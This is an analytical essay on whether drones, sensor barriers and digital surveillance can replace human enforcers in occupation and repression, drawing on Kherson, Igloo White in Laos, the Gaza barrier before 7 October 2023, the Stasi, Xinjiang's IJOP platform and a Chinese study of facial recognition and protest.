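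Much of Russia's daily control over residents depends on documents. Russia has pressed residents to take Russian passports by making it hard to draw a pension, get medical care or keep property without one, and by treating those who refuse as foreigners whom it can deport. Residents who apply must go to an office and give their name and address, while those who don't will sooner or later need a doctor or meet a patrol that asks for papers. The occupiers thus learn who has obeyed without searching for them, much as the Paris police did when they ordered Jews to register.

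A passport shows only outward compliance. Someone who takes one to keep a pension may still send the Ukrainian army the position of a Russian fuel depot, so the security services also rely on searches, phone checks and informers. The cost of this policing is hard to separate from the cost of the army at the front, which would be in these provinces anyway. The Russian administration does not use drones to govern, although a senior UN official said in March 2026 that short-range drones were the leading cause of civilian casualties in both government-held and occupied territory, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026).

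Russia has used both ground occupation and drone attacks in Kherson. For eight months in 2022 it had soldiers in the streets and its own appointees in government offices, and it could introduce its currency and stage a referendum on annexation. It lost that power when its troops withdrew, and more than two years of drone attacks have not restored it. But Russia has not really tried to govern the city by drone, so this case does not show that doing so is impossible.

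### What an operator can check from above

An attacker using only aircraft or drones can kill people, destroy their homes and drive them out of an area. To govern them, it must also be able to give an order to someone who can carry it out, and then check whether they did. The RAF could do this where sheikhs answered for their tribes and officials could count the rifles, but not in the hills around Sulaymaniyah, where Sheikh Mahmud had no intention of obeying and no official could safely go to check.

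Drone operators at Kherson can enforce a few rules, such as keeping drivers off a road, because they can see from the air whether people have obeyed. They cannot see whether a shopkeeper has paid a tax or a teacher has changed her lessons. Obeying does not make residents safe, because operators also attack people in their yards and houses. In the first section's terms for punishment, the risk to a person who complies, *c*, is close to the risk to one who resists, *r*, as long as both stay in the city, so leaving is the only reliable way to reduce the risk.

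The commission found that operators in Kherson had often watched an area long enough to know that their targets were civilians, and attacked them anyway. They chose to punish indiscriminately, so better identification, even a camera that could recognise every face, would not have protected the people there.

It could have made more difference in Iraq. If a pilot had known which household was hiding its rifles, he could have spared the others, and families that complied would have been safer. But British officials often held a whole tribe responsible on purpose, so that its members would put pressure on anyone who held out. Selective bombing would have removed that pressure and required an intelligence officer to know every household instead of a few dozen sheikhs.

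An occupier with modern drones and a list of names could follow a known organiser to a meeting, or enforce a curfew on one person while leaving the neighbours alone. But it would still need informers, intercepted messages or official records to draw up the list. It would also need a punishment short of killing, because people who expect to be killed for paying a tax late have little reason to come forward and pay. Arrests, searches and fines normally require people on the ground, although an occupier that controlled bank accounts and phones could impose some penalties remotely.

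How much an occupier needs such people depends on what it wants from the territory. If Russia wanted only an empty strip along the Dnipro, drones and artillery might be enough. If it wanted the port of Kherson to work again, it would have to let dockers walk to work safely, pay them, and identify any who sabotaged the cranes.

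## Sensor barriers: Laos from 1967 and Gaza until October 2023

Pilots and drone operators can attack only targets that somebody has found, and finding them takes many hours of watching. In Laos, the United States tried to leave the watching to sensors and send aircraft only where the sensors detected something. Israel later built a barrier around Gaza on a similar principle. Both countries wanted to stop movement across a line, which is simpler than governing a town, so machines had a better chance of replacing soldiers in these cases than in most occupations.

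### How Igloo White worked

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large numbers of troops to block the roads. By 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam, and a consultant suggested a 160-mile barrier across Vietnam and Laos instead. The American chiefs of staff objected that clearing and securing the ground would take six or seven divisions, or around 100,000 soldiers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). General Westmoreland thought no fence would work without men to cover it by fire, perhaps a battalion roughly every mile.

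McNamara went ahead with a design by a group of university scientists. Marines started on the section inside Vietnam but finished only four strongpoints. The section in Laos, known as Igloo White, needed no garrison and began operating in late 1967.

Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the trail. Some detected ground vibrations, while others picked up engines and voices. Their signals were too weak to travel far, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. The computers matched each signal to a location on a map of known roads. When several sensors responded in turn, analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction, and attack aircraft could sometimes reach it within five minutes. The sensors could not pinpoint individual trucks, so pilots bombed the area where the trucks were expected to be.

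The machines did little except detect. About 400 people worked at the centre, each of the early relay aircraft carried a crew of 17 or 18, and other crews had to keep dropping new sensors because the batteries ran down within weeks. In the cost formula, the system replaced soldiers on the ground with a large *A*. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, puts the setup cost at just over $2 billion, including guided bombs and changes to aircraft, and the running costs at about $200 million a year. Another passage says that operating the system cost at least as much as setting it up, which would average $400 million a year or more over five years.

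### Counting trucks

The Air Force measured its success by the number of trucks destroyed or damaged during each dry season, when most of the traffic moved. In 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee reported that most American officials discounted the figures by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) discounted them by 75 percent.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed | Less 30% | Less 75% |
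|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Gilster's *Air War in SE Asia* reports intelligence estimates that North Vietnam had only 2,500 to 3,000 trucks in Laos in the last of these seasons, so the pilots were claiming to have hit the whole fleet about seven times. One reason may be that the same truck could be counted more than once. White House papers in the National Security Council's *Laotian Logistics and the Intelligence Community* (1971) cite a DIA estimate that the North Vietnamese could repair 75 percent of the damaged trucks. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found a rough match between the claims and the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. But the imports Nalty gives, fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970, fit the claims for the first two seasons much better than the claim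 for the third.

Even an accurate total would not show how much the sensors contributed. The White House papers credit 70 percent of the trucks to the AC-130, a gunship with its own infrared and low-light cameras, whose crews found most of their targets themselves. In the technique closest to an automated attack, pilots flew at night and bombed points that analysts had calculated from sensor readings. Project CHECO, a wartime Air Force history programme, counted 2,586 of these strikes from October 1970 to April 1971 and 338 trucks destroyed, less than 2 percent of the season's claims. The real number may have been higher, because clouds often kept crews from seeing what they had hit. It may also have been much lower. Alton Slay, the general in charge of operations at the air force command running the campaign, doubted that anyone could prove the technique had destroyed a single truck.

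### How the supplies got through

Gilster estimates that 40,000 to 50,000 people ran and defended the trail. They hid the roads under foliage, drove at night in short relays and built bypasses around bombed stretches. They also destroyed sensors or set off false readings, and their anti-aircraft guns forced many American crews to fly too high to see well. A Pentagon analyst cited by Nalty estimated that more than two-thirds of the supplies that started down the trail reached the battlefield. This was enough, because the North Vietnamese could choose when to fight and needed few supplies between battles.

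The American agencies disagreed about whether the traffic was growing. In March 1971 the CIA expected shipments to exceed the previous year's, while the DIA thought much less was getting through. An aide to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, pointed out that both could be right if more supplies entered the trail but fewer came out. The aide still called the dispute an episode in "the continuous intelligence scandal of the Vietnam war".

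A year later North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, some of which had come down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, looked into why the warning had failed and concluded that the sensors were not to blame. They covered only the roads the Americans already knew about, and much of the equipment had probably come by others. He thought a much denser network, with more reconnaissance to find the roads, could have detected the build-up, but that it would have been too expensive and led to too many deaths.

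Analysts monitoring the trail rarely had to ask whose truck they had detected, because nearly every truck on it was carrying supplies for the North Vietnamese. When officials considered using the same sensors to monitor a ceasefire, General Lucius Clay objected that the sensors could not distinguish "friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic". Most traffic in an occupied city is neutral, so a sensor that detects only a passing engine would be of little use there.

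### The Gaza barrier

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, and the Islamist movement Hamas took power there in 2007. Israel kept control of the airspace, the coast and most of the land border. The United Nations therefore still regarded Gaza as occupied, which Israel disputed. Israel no longer had to police about two million people, but it had to stop armed groups from crossing into its towns. Hamas had tunnelled under the older border fence, most notably during the 2014 war.

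In December 2021, after three and a half years of work, Israel completed a new barrier about 65 kilometres long on the Gaza border. It cost about 3.5 billion shekels, or $1.1 billion. The barrier had a six-metre steel fence with cameras and radar above ground, and a concrete wall with sensors to detect digging below. Soldiers in control rooms could remotely fire machine guns mounted along the border. Enforcement was not fully automated, because a person still decided whether to shoot, but a few soldiers could watch a long stretch of fence from indoors.

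The barrier seems to have worked well against tunnels. After fighting in May 2021, when most of the underground wall was in place, the army concluded that the wall had reduced infiltration to a minimum, according to the German broadcaster DW. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, reports that the army's later inquiry found the border defences had forced Hamas to plan an attack that did not depend on tunnels. But the record is short, because Hamas broke through less than two years after Israel finished the barrier, and for most of that time it was avoiding a major fight while it prepared.

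The older fence had already proved unable to stop crowds by itself. When thousands of Palestinians demonstrated beside it in 2018 and 2019, Israel used soldiers and snipers to keep them back and killed more than 200 people.

The same inquiry found that confidence in the new barrier had led the army to station fewer troops along the border. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) reports that the remaining force was the minimum for everyday threats. The army also kept fewer troops there because it regarded Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah as its main opponents and needed troops in the West Bank.

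### What failed on 7 October 2023

According to Israeli army figures reported by the news agency JNS, some 5,500 attackers led by Hamas entered Israel through 114 breaches in the fence early on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday, under cover of rockets and drones. A few came by sea or air. The attackers killed about 1,200 people, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, and took about 250 hostages. The army published its first findings in February 2025, and a review team appointed by the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, later examined them.

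The attackers first disabled cameras and remotely operated guns, then got through the fence in many places at once. They did not need to tunnel, so the underground wall did not fail. Even with every gun working, the system might not have stopped thousands of people arriving together, because it relied on a small number of operators and Israel had designed it mainly for small groups.

Commanders had also dismissed useful warnings from the border cameras and other sources. In 2022, military intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack, which intelligence officers called "Jericho Wall". According to the British radio station LBC, the inquiry found that officers had generally treated such information as an unrealistic plan and had become "addicted" to precise intelligence. In the months before the attack, soldiers who watched the cameras reported unusual training near the fence, but their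 superiors minimised the reports. On the night before the attack, signs of activity reached the offices of the prime minister and the defence minister, but their military secretaries did not wake them.

The third failure was the lack of troops who could respond. The attackers overpowered hundreds of soldiers at the border and met little resistance for hours. In a summary quoted by Al-Monitor (2025), the army admitted that its Gaza Division "was overrun in the early hours of the war". According to the American research institute FDD (2025), the attack also disrupted the chain of command so badly that the general staff could not form an accurate picture and responded slowly with too few troops. The general staff learned only later that the division had been out of action for several hours.

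These failures made one another worse. Trust in the barrier made it easier for officers to believe that Hamas's plan was unrealistic, and helped justify a small garrison. Suppose the machines, the warnings and the reserves each had a one-in-ten chance of failing against a major attack. If these failures were independent, all three would occur together in one attack in a thousand. But if the army ignores warnings and sends its reserves elsewhere because it trusts the machines, the chance that all three fail could be close to one in ten.

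Zamir's review faulted the general staff for underestimating Hamas, the intelligence directorate for giving no early warning, and the Gaza Division for not adjusting its deployment, according to Israel National News. The army was investigating itself, which is a reason for caution about how it divided the blame, but the findings are embarrassing enough to be credible.

### The cost of sending soldiers back

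Israel then went to war in Gaza and killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. By the end of 2024 the conflict had cost it about 142 billion shekels, according to the State Comptroller of Israel (2025). About 37 billion of that paid for reserve service in 2024 alone, more than ten times the price of the barrier. These figures also cover the fighting in Lebanon and elsewhere, so they do not show what it cost to hold Gaza.

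Israeli officials and newspapers have published several estimates of what ruling Gaza would cost. The last column in this table assumes 2.1 million inhabitants.

| Estimate | Billion shekels a year | Dollars per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|
| Report to security officials, May 2024 | 20 | 2,600 |
| *Israel Hayom*, August 2025 | 60 to 130 | 8,300 to 17,900 |
| Finance and defence officials, August 2025 | 128 | 16,300 |

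The first estimate, which Dawn passes on from Israeli reporting, is for a military government with a staff of about 400, with five military units remaining in Gaza. It excludes an unknown sum for rebuilding. The second, from the newspaper Israel Hayom (2025), includes food for the population and part of the education system, but the largest item is keeping army divisions in Gaza with rotating reservists. In the third, from Ynetnews' *Cost of Israeli control of Gaza could exceed $50 billion a year*, officials put the cost of calling up reservists and arming the troops at 350 million shekels a day. The table shows this rate extended over a whole year. This is the cost of conquering Gaza, and a quieter occupation should be cheaper.

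Even the lowest estimate is about seven times what European Union governments spend per inhabitant on policing. It is also about twice Gaza's output before the war, so Israel could not have recovered the money in taxes. A barrier looked attractive because building it would cost about as much as nine weeks of the cheapest version of military rule.

Israel has not tested these estimates in full, because since the ceasefire of October 2025 it has mostly held land rather than people. Its troops withdrew behind a boundary called the Yellow Line, leaving nearly all of Gaza's inhabitants on the other side. By October 2026 the army controlled about 64 percent of the territory and was pushing the line forward, according to *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026). *Israel prepares for renewed Gaza ground offensive* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reported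 in September that Hamas was rebuilding its government beyond the line. In early December soldiers were still holding the line, and an international force was due to enter Gaza the following month, according to *אתגר השחיקה* (Ben Kimon, 2026), a Hebrew report on the strain of the deployment.

The army is still paying for sensors, and now also for people to back them up. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure*, describes a new barrier above and below ground and an intelligence unit that uses AI to process information. The army has also built fortified posts and enlarged its readiness forces.

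Keeping those people in place has been hard. Kempinski (2026) reports in *IDF overhaul* that combat reservists have recently served an average of about 90 days a year, and that the army plans to cap this at 58 in 2027 and withdraw several battalions from its fronts, including Gaza. The army cited exhaustion, worn equipment and missed training. Even after the cuts, it intends to keep more troops deployed than it had on the eve of the attack.

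### The price of a rare disaster

A barrier that works on most days and fails badly on one makes *L*, the yearly losses to resistance, look small until the year it fails. A better estimate includes the risk:

*L* = ordinary losses + *q* × *B*

Here *q* is the chance of a major breach in a given year and *B* is what the breach would cost. If trusting the barrier allowed Israel to keep 5,000 fewer soldiers near Gaza and saved 400,000 shekels a year on each (both numbers are invented), it saved 2 billion shekels a year. For *B*, the calculation uses the Bank of Israel's forecast, cited by the comptroller, that the war would cost 250 billion shekels from 2023 to 2025, and it leaves out the deaths. The smaller garrison then saves money only if it raises *q* by less than 0.8 percentage points, or one additional breach every 125 years. The 250 billion may not all belong in *B*, because Israel chose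 how to respond to the attack and spent some of the money on other fronts, but halving it only changes the answer to about one additional breach every 62 years.

A few quiet years can't show that the risk is this low. The barrier stood for 22 months before the attack. If the chance of a major breach had been 30 percent a year, the chance of getting through 22 months without one would still have been

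(1 − 0.3)^(22/12) ≈ 0.52

A very unsafe barrier would therefore have had a clean record about half the time. The older fence gives a longer record, but it had different equipment, and militants had crossed under it several times. Past reliability is an even poorer guide when an opponent chooses when to attack. Hamas had been developing its plan since 2016 and could wait until it was ready, so the number of ordinary intruders the cameras caught in the meantime is weak evidence of how the cameras would perform against a planned attack.

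The calculation is evidence against thin garrisons rather than against barriers. Israel could have kept both the sensors and the 5,000 soldiers, and the barrier would still have been useful against tunnels and small groups.

### Would people behind the barrier have been enough?

The best evidence that sensors work better with soldiers nearby comes from the Vietnam War. In January 1968 the Americans diverted sensors to Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege near the border with Laos. The sensors tracked the besieging troops very effectively, as even the Marines, who had opposed the barrier project, acknowledged. The defenders knew roughly where the enemy was and had artillery and infantry ready to act on the readings, whereas on the trail most of the trucks that escaped the bombs drove on.

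An earlier bombing campaign suggests the same thing. In the spring of 1944, according to Gilster, the Allies tried to cut off the German army's supplies in Italy by bombing its roads and railways, but over nearly two months German ammunition stocks rose from 32,750 to 37,450 tonnes. In May the Allies also attacked on the ground. The Germans used up supplies much faster, and within three weeks they were retreating. The bombing had helped, because it kept them from moving men and supplies to where they were needed. Nalty similarly concludes that air attacks on the supply routes in Laos could not succeed unless ground fighting was wearing the enemy down at the same time.

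It is less certain that ground troops would have saved the effort in Laos. Westmoreland later claimed that four divisions at most would have been enough to cut the trail. But he was defending his own record, and the chiefs of staff had wanted six or seven divisions just to clear and secure a barrier. The troops would also have taken heavy casualties in jungle that hid their opponents. A sensor system that needs four divisions to work does not replace soldiers, though it may still be worth having.

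More soldiers on the Gaza fence might not have changed much by themselves, since commanders who expected a quiet holiday could have been surprised even with twice as many soldiers. A rested force an hour away would probably have helped more, because it could have responded even after everyone had missed the warnings. This is a guess, and the force would also have needed working communications to know where to go.

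Laos and Gaza are a biased sample of barriers because both are famous for failing. Israel's fence along the Egyptian border, largely completed by 2013, gets far less attention. Unauthorised crossings there fell from about 17,000 in 2011 to fewer than a hundred in 2013. The fence explains only part of that fall, because soldiers patrolled it and Israel also began to detain people who crossed. Unlike the forces that got past the barriers in Laos and Gaza, most of these people were unarmed migrants who arrived in small groups and had no organisation that could spend years planning a way through.

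Neither Laos nor Gaza shows how a barrier would perform if machines could also do the work of the reserve, because both systems depended on people to interpret the sensor readings and go where they indicated. Armed machines behind the line would not need holiday leave and could be cheaper than a battalion, but they would work as a reserve only if an attack that disabled the cameras left them working.

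## Xinjiang: digital surveillance with more police

Xinjiang, in the far west of China, has about 25 million people, of whom about 13 million are Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The government uses cameras, checkpoints and databases there to watch the inhabitants, rather than a border as with the sensors around Gaza. China regards Xinjiang as its own territory and denies that it is an occupier, but the state holds much of the population there by force. As the surveillance system grew, Xinjiang recruited police on a scale that no Chinese region had attempted before. If digital surveillance replaces enforcers, the region should have needed fewer of them.

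### Surveillance by hand in East Germany

East Germany shows how many people it takes to watch a population with little help from computers. Its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, opened mail, eavesdropped on critics, secretly searched their flats and disrupted opposition groups. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the archive of its records. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, or 5.7 employees and 11.8 informers per 1,000 inhabitants.

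The informers cost far less than the employees, because most of them had ordinary jobs and reported on people they already knew. As neighbours and colleagues, they supplied the information that Kalyvas found occupiers lack. Some of the full-time employees spied abroad or guarded government buildings, so fewer than 5.7 per 1,000 were watching East Germans. But the state also had ordinary police and interior ministry troops. These brought the total, excluding informers, to nearly 12 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants, about four times the ordinary police ratio.

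This did not save the government. In the autumn of 1989 huge crowds demonstrated in the open while Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and from 4 December citizens occupied the Stasi's offices. By then the Stasi could easily find its opponents, but there were too many to arrest.

### From a database to a police visit

Xinjiang's main surveillance system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It combines records on residents, flags some of them as suspicious and prompts officials to investigate. The most detailed account of it is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), for which a German security company reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use. The app's code showed what officials had to collect and investigate. Human Rights Watch did not learn exactly how the platform analyses the data, because it had no password for the app and could not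 examine the central database.

Machines collect part of the data. Cameras, some with facial recognition, record people in the street, and devices called wifi sniffers pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also receives data from checkpoints and from visitor registration systems at schools and housing estates, and it tracks electricity use, petrol purchases and probably parcel deliveries. Officials enter the rest by hand, including a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car. The platform links everything to the person's national identity number. In a separate programme, the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

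Much of the flagging seems to follow simple rules. If the driver of a car is not its registered owner, for example, the platform prompts an official to investigate the driver. It also flags people who use someone else's phone, consume an unusual amount of electricity, or leave their home district without permission. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and lists avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours as warning signs. A person's relatives can also prompt an investigation, for instance if one of them has links abroad.

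An official then receives the case on the app, investigates it and files a report. The platform can also send a warning to a checkpoint, where guards stop the person. It also produces lists of people for officials to consider detaining. An Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune (2025), found that technology from American companies had helped the authorities track and grade virtually the entire Uyghur population.

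The app also monitors the officials. It records their location when they submit information and scores them on the tasks they complete, so supervisors can check their work without following them around. An occupier that rules through frightened or unwilling officials, as Germany did in Norway, has to spend a lot on such checks, and in Xinjiang the software made them cheaper.

In 2019, Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card at a shopping centre checkpoint and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and the guards pulled her aside, according to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020). She normally got past such checkpoints by pretending that she had forgotten her card and acting like a wealthy student from the Han majority. The camera could identify her in seconds, but people were still needed to make her stand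 in front of it and to respond to the alarm.

### Police every few hundred metres

Xinjiang does not publish its police numbers, so researchers have had to estimate them. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) used job advertisements to study the police build-up. Zenz (2018) presented the figures to a committee of the US Congress.

Recruitment began to grow well before the platform existed. In July 2009, riots broke out in the regional capital, Urumqi, and the local police could not contain them. Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 armed and special police from other parts of China. Over the next few years Xinjiang advertised about twice as many security jobs as before, and in 2012 it began a programme to put a police officer in every village.

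From 2014 it also invested heavily in cameras and data systems. By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. If those people worked in three equal shifts, each would have had about 480 cameras to watch, so nobody can have been watching most of the footage live. The city had also divided its neighbourhoods into 6,281 small zones, or grids, patrolled by an estimated 86,000 police, assistants and volunteers. That is roughly 25 per 1,000 residents in a city of about 3.5 million, though the volunteers did not patrol full time.

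The largest increase came after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. He had already covered Tibet with small neighbourhood police posts, called convenience police stations, and he introduced them in Xinjiang. By March 2017 the region had built or renovated about 7,300. The densest parts of Urumqi and Kashgar had one every 300 to 500 metres.

In Chen's first year, Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security jobs, 13 times the yearly average from 2009 to 2015. Most were for assistant police, low-skilled staff who patrolled, ran checkpoints and searched people's phones, often in 24-hour shifts. Xinjiang advertised for about 12 assistants for each new police post.

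Zenz and Leibold estimated from these advertisements that Xinjiang had 112,886 police in 2017, or 4.8 per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 2.1 per 1,000 for China as a whole. The national figure seems slightly high, since they assumed 2.6 million officers for nearly 1.4 billion people, which comes to 1.9 per 1,000. For Xinjiang, they assumed that the region filled three-quarters of the jobs it advertised. If it filled only half, the density was about 3.4 per 1,000, and if it filled them all, it was just over 6.

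Even the highest of these figures leaves out a large part of the security forces. The advocacy group UHRP (2023) notes that the count excludes the People's Armed Police, a national paramilitary force, and the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms and towns across the region. The count also leaves out the many local officials who help the police.

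Spending grew along with the workforce. An article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, reports that the public security budget had risen by 356 percent since the 2009 riots. Investment in telecommunications, software and information technology doubled to 10.1 billion yuan between 2013 and 2014, and the government planned to spend 24 billion in 2017. Some of that money paid for ordinary phone and internet networks, so the investment figures are only a rough guide to surveillance spending.

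Xinjiang could afford to hire so many people because wages were low. In the southern prefecture of Kashgar, the average disposable income in 2016 was 11,273 yuan, about €1,500. If an assistant police officer cost the state four times that, Xinjiang could employ 16 of them for the cost of one European officer. With *w* so low, the government had little reason to save labour, so its decision to hire is weak evidence of what a state with expensive police would do.

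Many of the recruits were Uyghurs. They made up 83 percent of those hired in three recruitment drives in Kashgar, although this was not a representative sample. Some joined because they had few other ways to earn a living, and some because they hoped the uniform would protect them. Like the French police under German occupation, they knew the language and the people. They were also hard to replace, and several of Zenz's sources said that officers who tried to resign were threatened with detention in a re-education camp.

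### Home visits and mass detention

Since 2014 the authorities have also sent 200,000 people from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit families and report on them. In October 2016 they added a campaign, "Becoming Family", which requires officials to stay regularly in the homes of Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. An official who stays overnight can learn things that a camera at the gate cannot record, such as whether the family prays and what they say about the government.

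The table compares this workforce with East Germany's. Zenz's testimony gives the figures for East German police and troops and cites a 2013 BBC estimate of 70,000 armed police in Xinjiang.

| Per 1,000 inhabitants | East Germany, 1988–89 | Xinjiang, about 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary police, including assistants | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Interior troops or armed police | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Full-time secret police | 5.7 | unknown |
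| Secret informers | 11.8 | unknown |
| Officials on home visits | not counted | 8.5 |
| Total of the known groups | about 23 | about 16 |

The totals include part-time work, since the visiting officials and most of the Stasi's informers had other jobs. The officials also may not all have served at the same time. The Xinjiang column leaves out secret police and informers, whose numbers China does not reveal. Even so, it shows no sign that digital surveillance allowed the state to manage with a small staff. In the row for ordinary police alone, Xinjiang's figure is slightly higher than East Germany's.

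By 2019, the authorities were holding up to a million people in political education camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. That would be about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims. The detainees had no right to a lawyer, and officials had detained many of them for things that were not crimes under Chinese law.

The Chinese government says it is fighting terrorism, separatism and religious extremism, and that the camps were vocational training centres. There had been serious attacks, including the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014. In a March 2019 policy paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials have said their surveillance systems target terrorists "with precision". Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the behaviour the platform flags has no clear connection to terrorism, and that finding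 genuine terrorists does not seem to be a central goal of the platform.

The government's own arrest figure also makes it hard to believe that detention was precisely targeted. If the camps held a million people, there were about 77 detainees for every terrorist the government said it had arrested in five years. The platform solved part of the identification problem by showing police who a person was, where they had been and whom they knew. Police could not use it to learn what the person intended, so officials judged intent by habits, contacts and religious practice.

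Punishment on such weak grounds makes obedience less safe, because people cannot know which ordinary action will send them to a camp. It may still have produced obedience, as Kalyvas's argument allows, because Uyghurs had no rival power nearby to shelter them. Zenz and Leibold report that the security measures also damaged other kinds of employment and led better-educated people to leave the region. These losses belong in *L* even though sabotage did not cause them.

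### What the state was still buying in 2026

The repression has continued since the build-up. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in August that mass detention, surveillance and limits on travel were continuing while the authorities promoted an image of normal life. Its *World Report 2026; China* (2026) says that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned. Families of detainees gave similar accounts in Amnesty International's *China* (2025), three years after the UN human rights office found serious violations in the region.

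The police are also still buying equipment. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, studied purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for C4ADS, an American research organisation. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. Kondi found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment and were acquiring AI systems that recognise faces and other physical traits. An earlier C4ADS study (2026) found that the Xinjiang branch of China Telecom, a state-owned company, ran at least four data centres in the region and had contracts with the Production and Construction Corps.

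Purchase records cannot show how many people work with the equipment. Zenz and Leibold's estimate ends in 2017, so it is unclear whether Xinjiang has since dismissed its assistant police, reassigned them or kept them in place. A fall in police numbers since then would be the best evidence that machines had taken over some police work, though the government might also have reduced the force because it felt more secure.

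### Facial recognition and protest across China

Better data exist for the country as a whole. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest in China's prefectures, the administrative divisions below provinces. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies had bought from facial recognition companies.

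They first found that unrest led to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) above average, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. This means a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or harmful even if it worked, as with troop numbers in hard wars.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Some weather makes unrest more likely, because it causes hardship or affects how easily crowds and police can gather. The economists used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather measures, including rain, wind and thunder, that best predicted unrest. Many of these combinations applied only on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Since the police cannot control the weather, the economists could test whether the same conditions produced less unrest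 in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

Leaving out the control variables and one very small term, their main estimate is

unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.23 × *W* × *F*

*W* is how strongly the weather favours unrest, and *F* is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. *W*, *F* and unrest are all measured in standard deviations from the average. When *W* is 1, unrest rises by 0.92 in a prefecture with average purchases (*F* = 0) and by 0.69 in one with higher purchases (*F* = 1). The extra facial recognition therefore reduces the weather's effect by 25%.

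Buying cameras alone made no detectable difference. The reduction was larger where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues put it at half, though the coefficients in their table imply about 60 percent. This suggests that the prospect of being identified deterred protesters, since cameras had little effect without software that could identify people. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local government.

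A prefecture that bought one standard deviation more facial recognition hired about six fewer police officers the following year, compared with an average of 59. The share of desk jobs among the new recruits rose by four or five percentage points. The police seem to have replaced some patrol officers with software and with people to read its output. But the estimate for total hiring is uncertain, because a difference at least this large would appear by chance about once in 15 tries if the technology had no effect.

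The saving is also small. Six fewer recruits a year in each of the 344 prefectures would total about 2,100, in a country with more than two million police. The data cover new recruits rather than everyone on the payroll, so a police force could have hired fewer officers and still taken on more contract guards or neighbourhood patrols.

The result for unrest also has limits. Police control purchases of facial recognition, though not the weather, so the prefectures that bought the most may have differed in ways that the economists could not measure. In the estimates for cameras and facial recognition together, larger purchases are also associated with more unrest when the weather is average. That could be because restless places buy more equipment, but either way the 60 percent is a reduction in the effect of bad conditions, not in all unrest. The news reports record only public events, so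 they would miss a worker who stopped protesting and started working slowly.

The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang in particular, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's regional government signed almost 40 percent of the region's police contracts for facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

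### Did surveillance replace police or create work for them?

In Xinjiang between 2016 and 2019, surveillance clearly supplemented human enforcement. It is harder to explain why the two grew together. Cameras and police may be complements, so that more of one makes the other more useful. When the platform flags a man because his electricity use has gone up, for example, somebody has to go and ask why. Without a database, the police would have no reason to visit him.

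In an invented example, a platform flags one in 500 of Xinjiang's 25 million people each week, and two officials spend two hours on each case. That makes 50,000 cases and 200,000 hours of work a week, enough to occupy 5,000 officials full time. If they send one in ten of those people to a camp for a year, the camps will hold 260,000 people after twelve months. With one member of staff for every ten detainees, the camps will need 26,000 staff, about five times the number of officials investigating cases.

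The other explanation is that Xinjiang needed so many people because it was still building the system. Officials had to visit every household to record its members, but much of that information, such as blood type, only has to be collected once. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could keep up so much labour-intensive investigation, and thought machines might later collect some of the information. The small drop in police hiring elsewhere in China is consistent with this explanation. But a database of a whole population needs constant updating, because people move, marry and change their phones. The platform also flagged many of those changes for new investigation.

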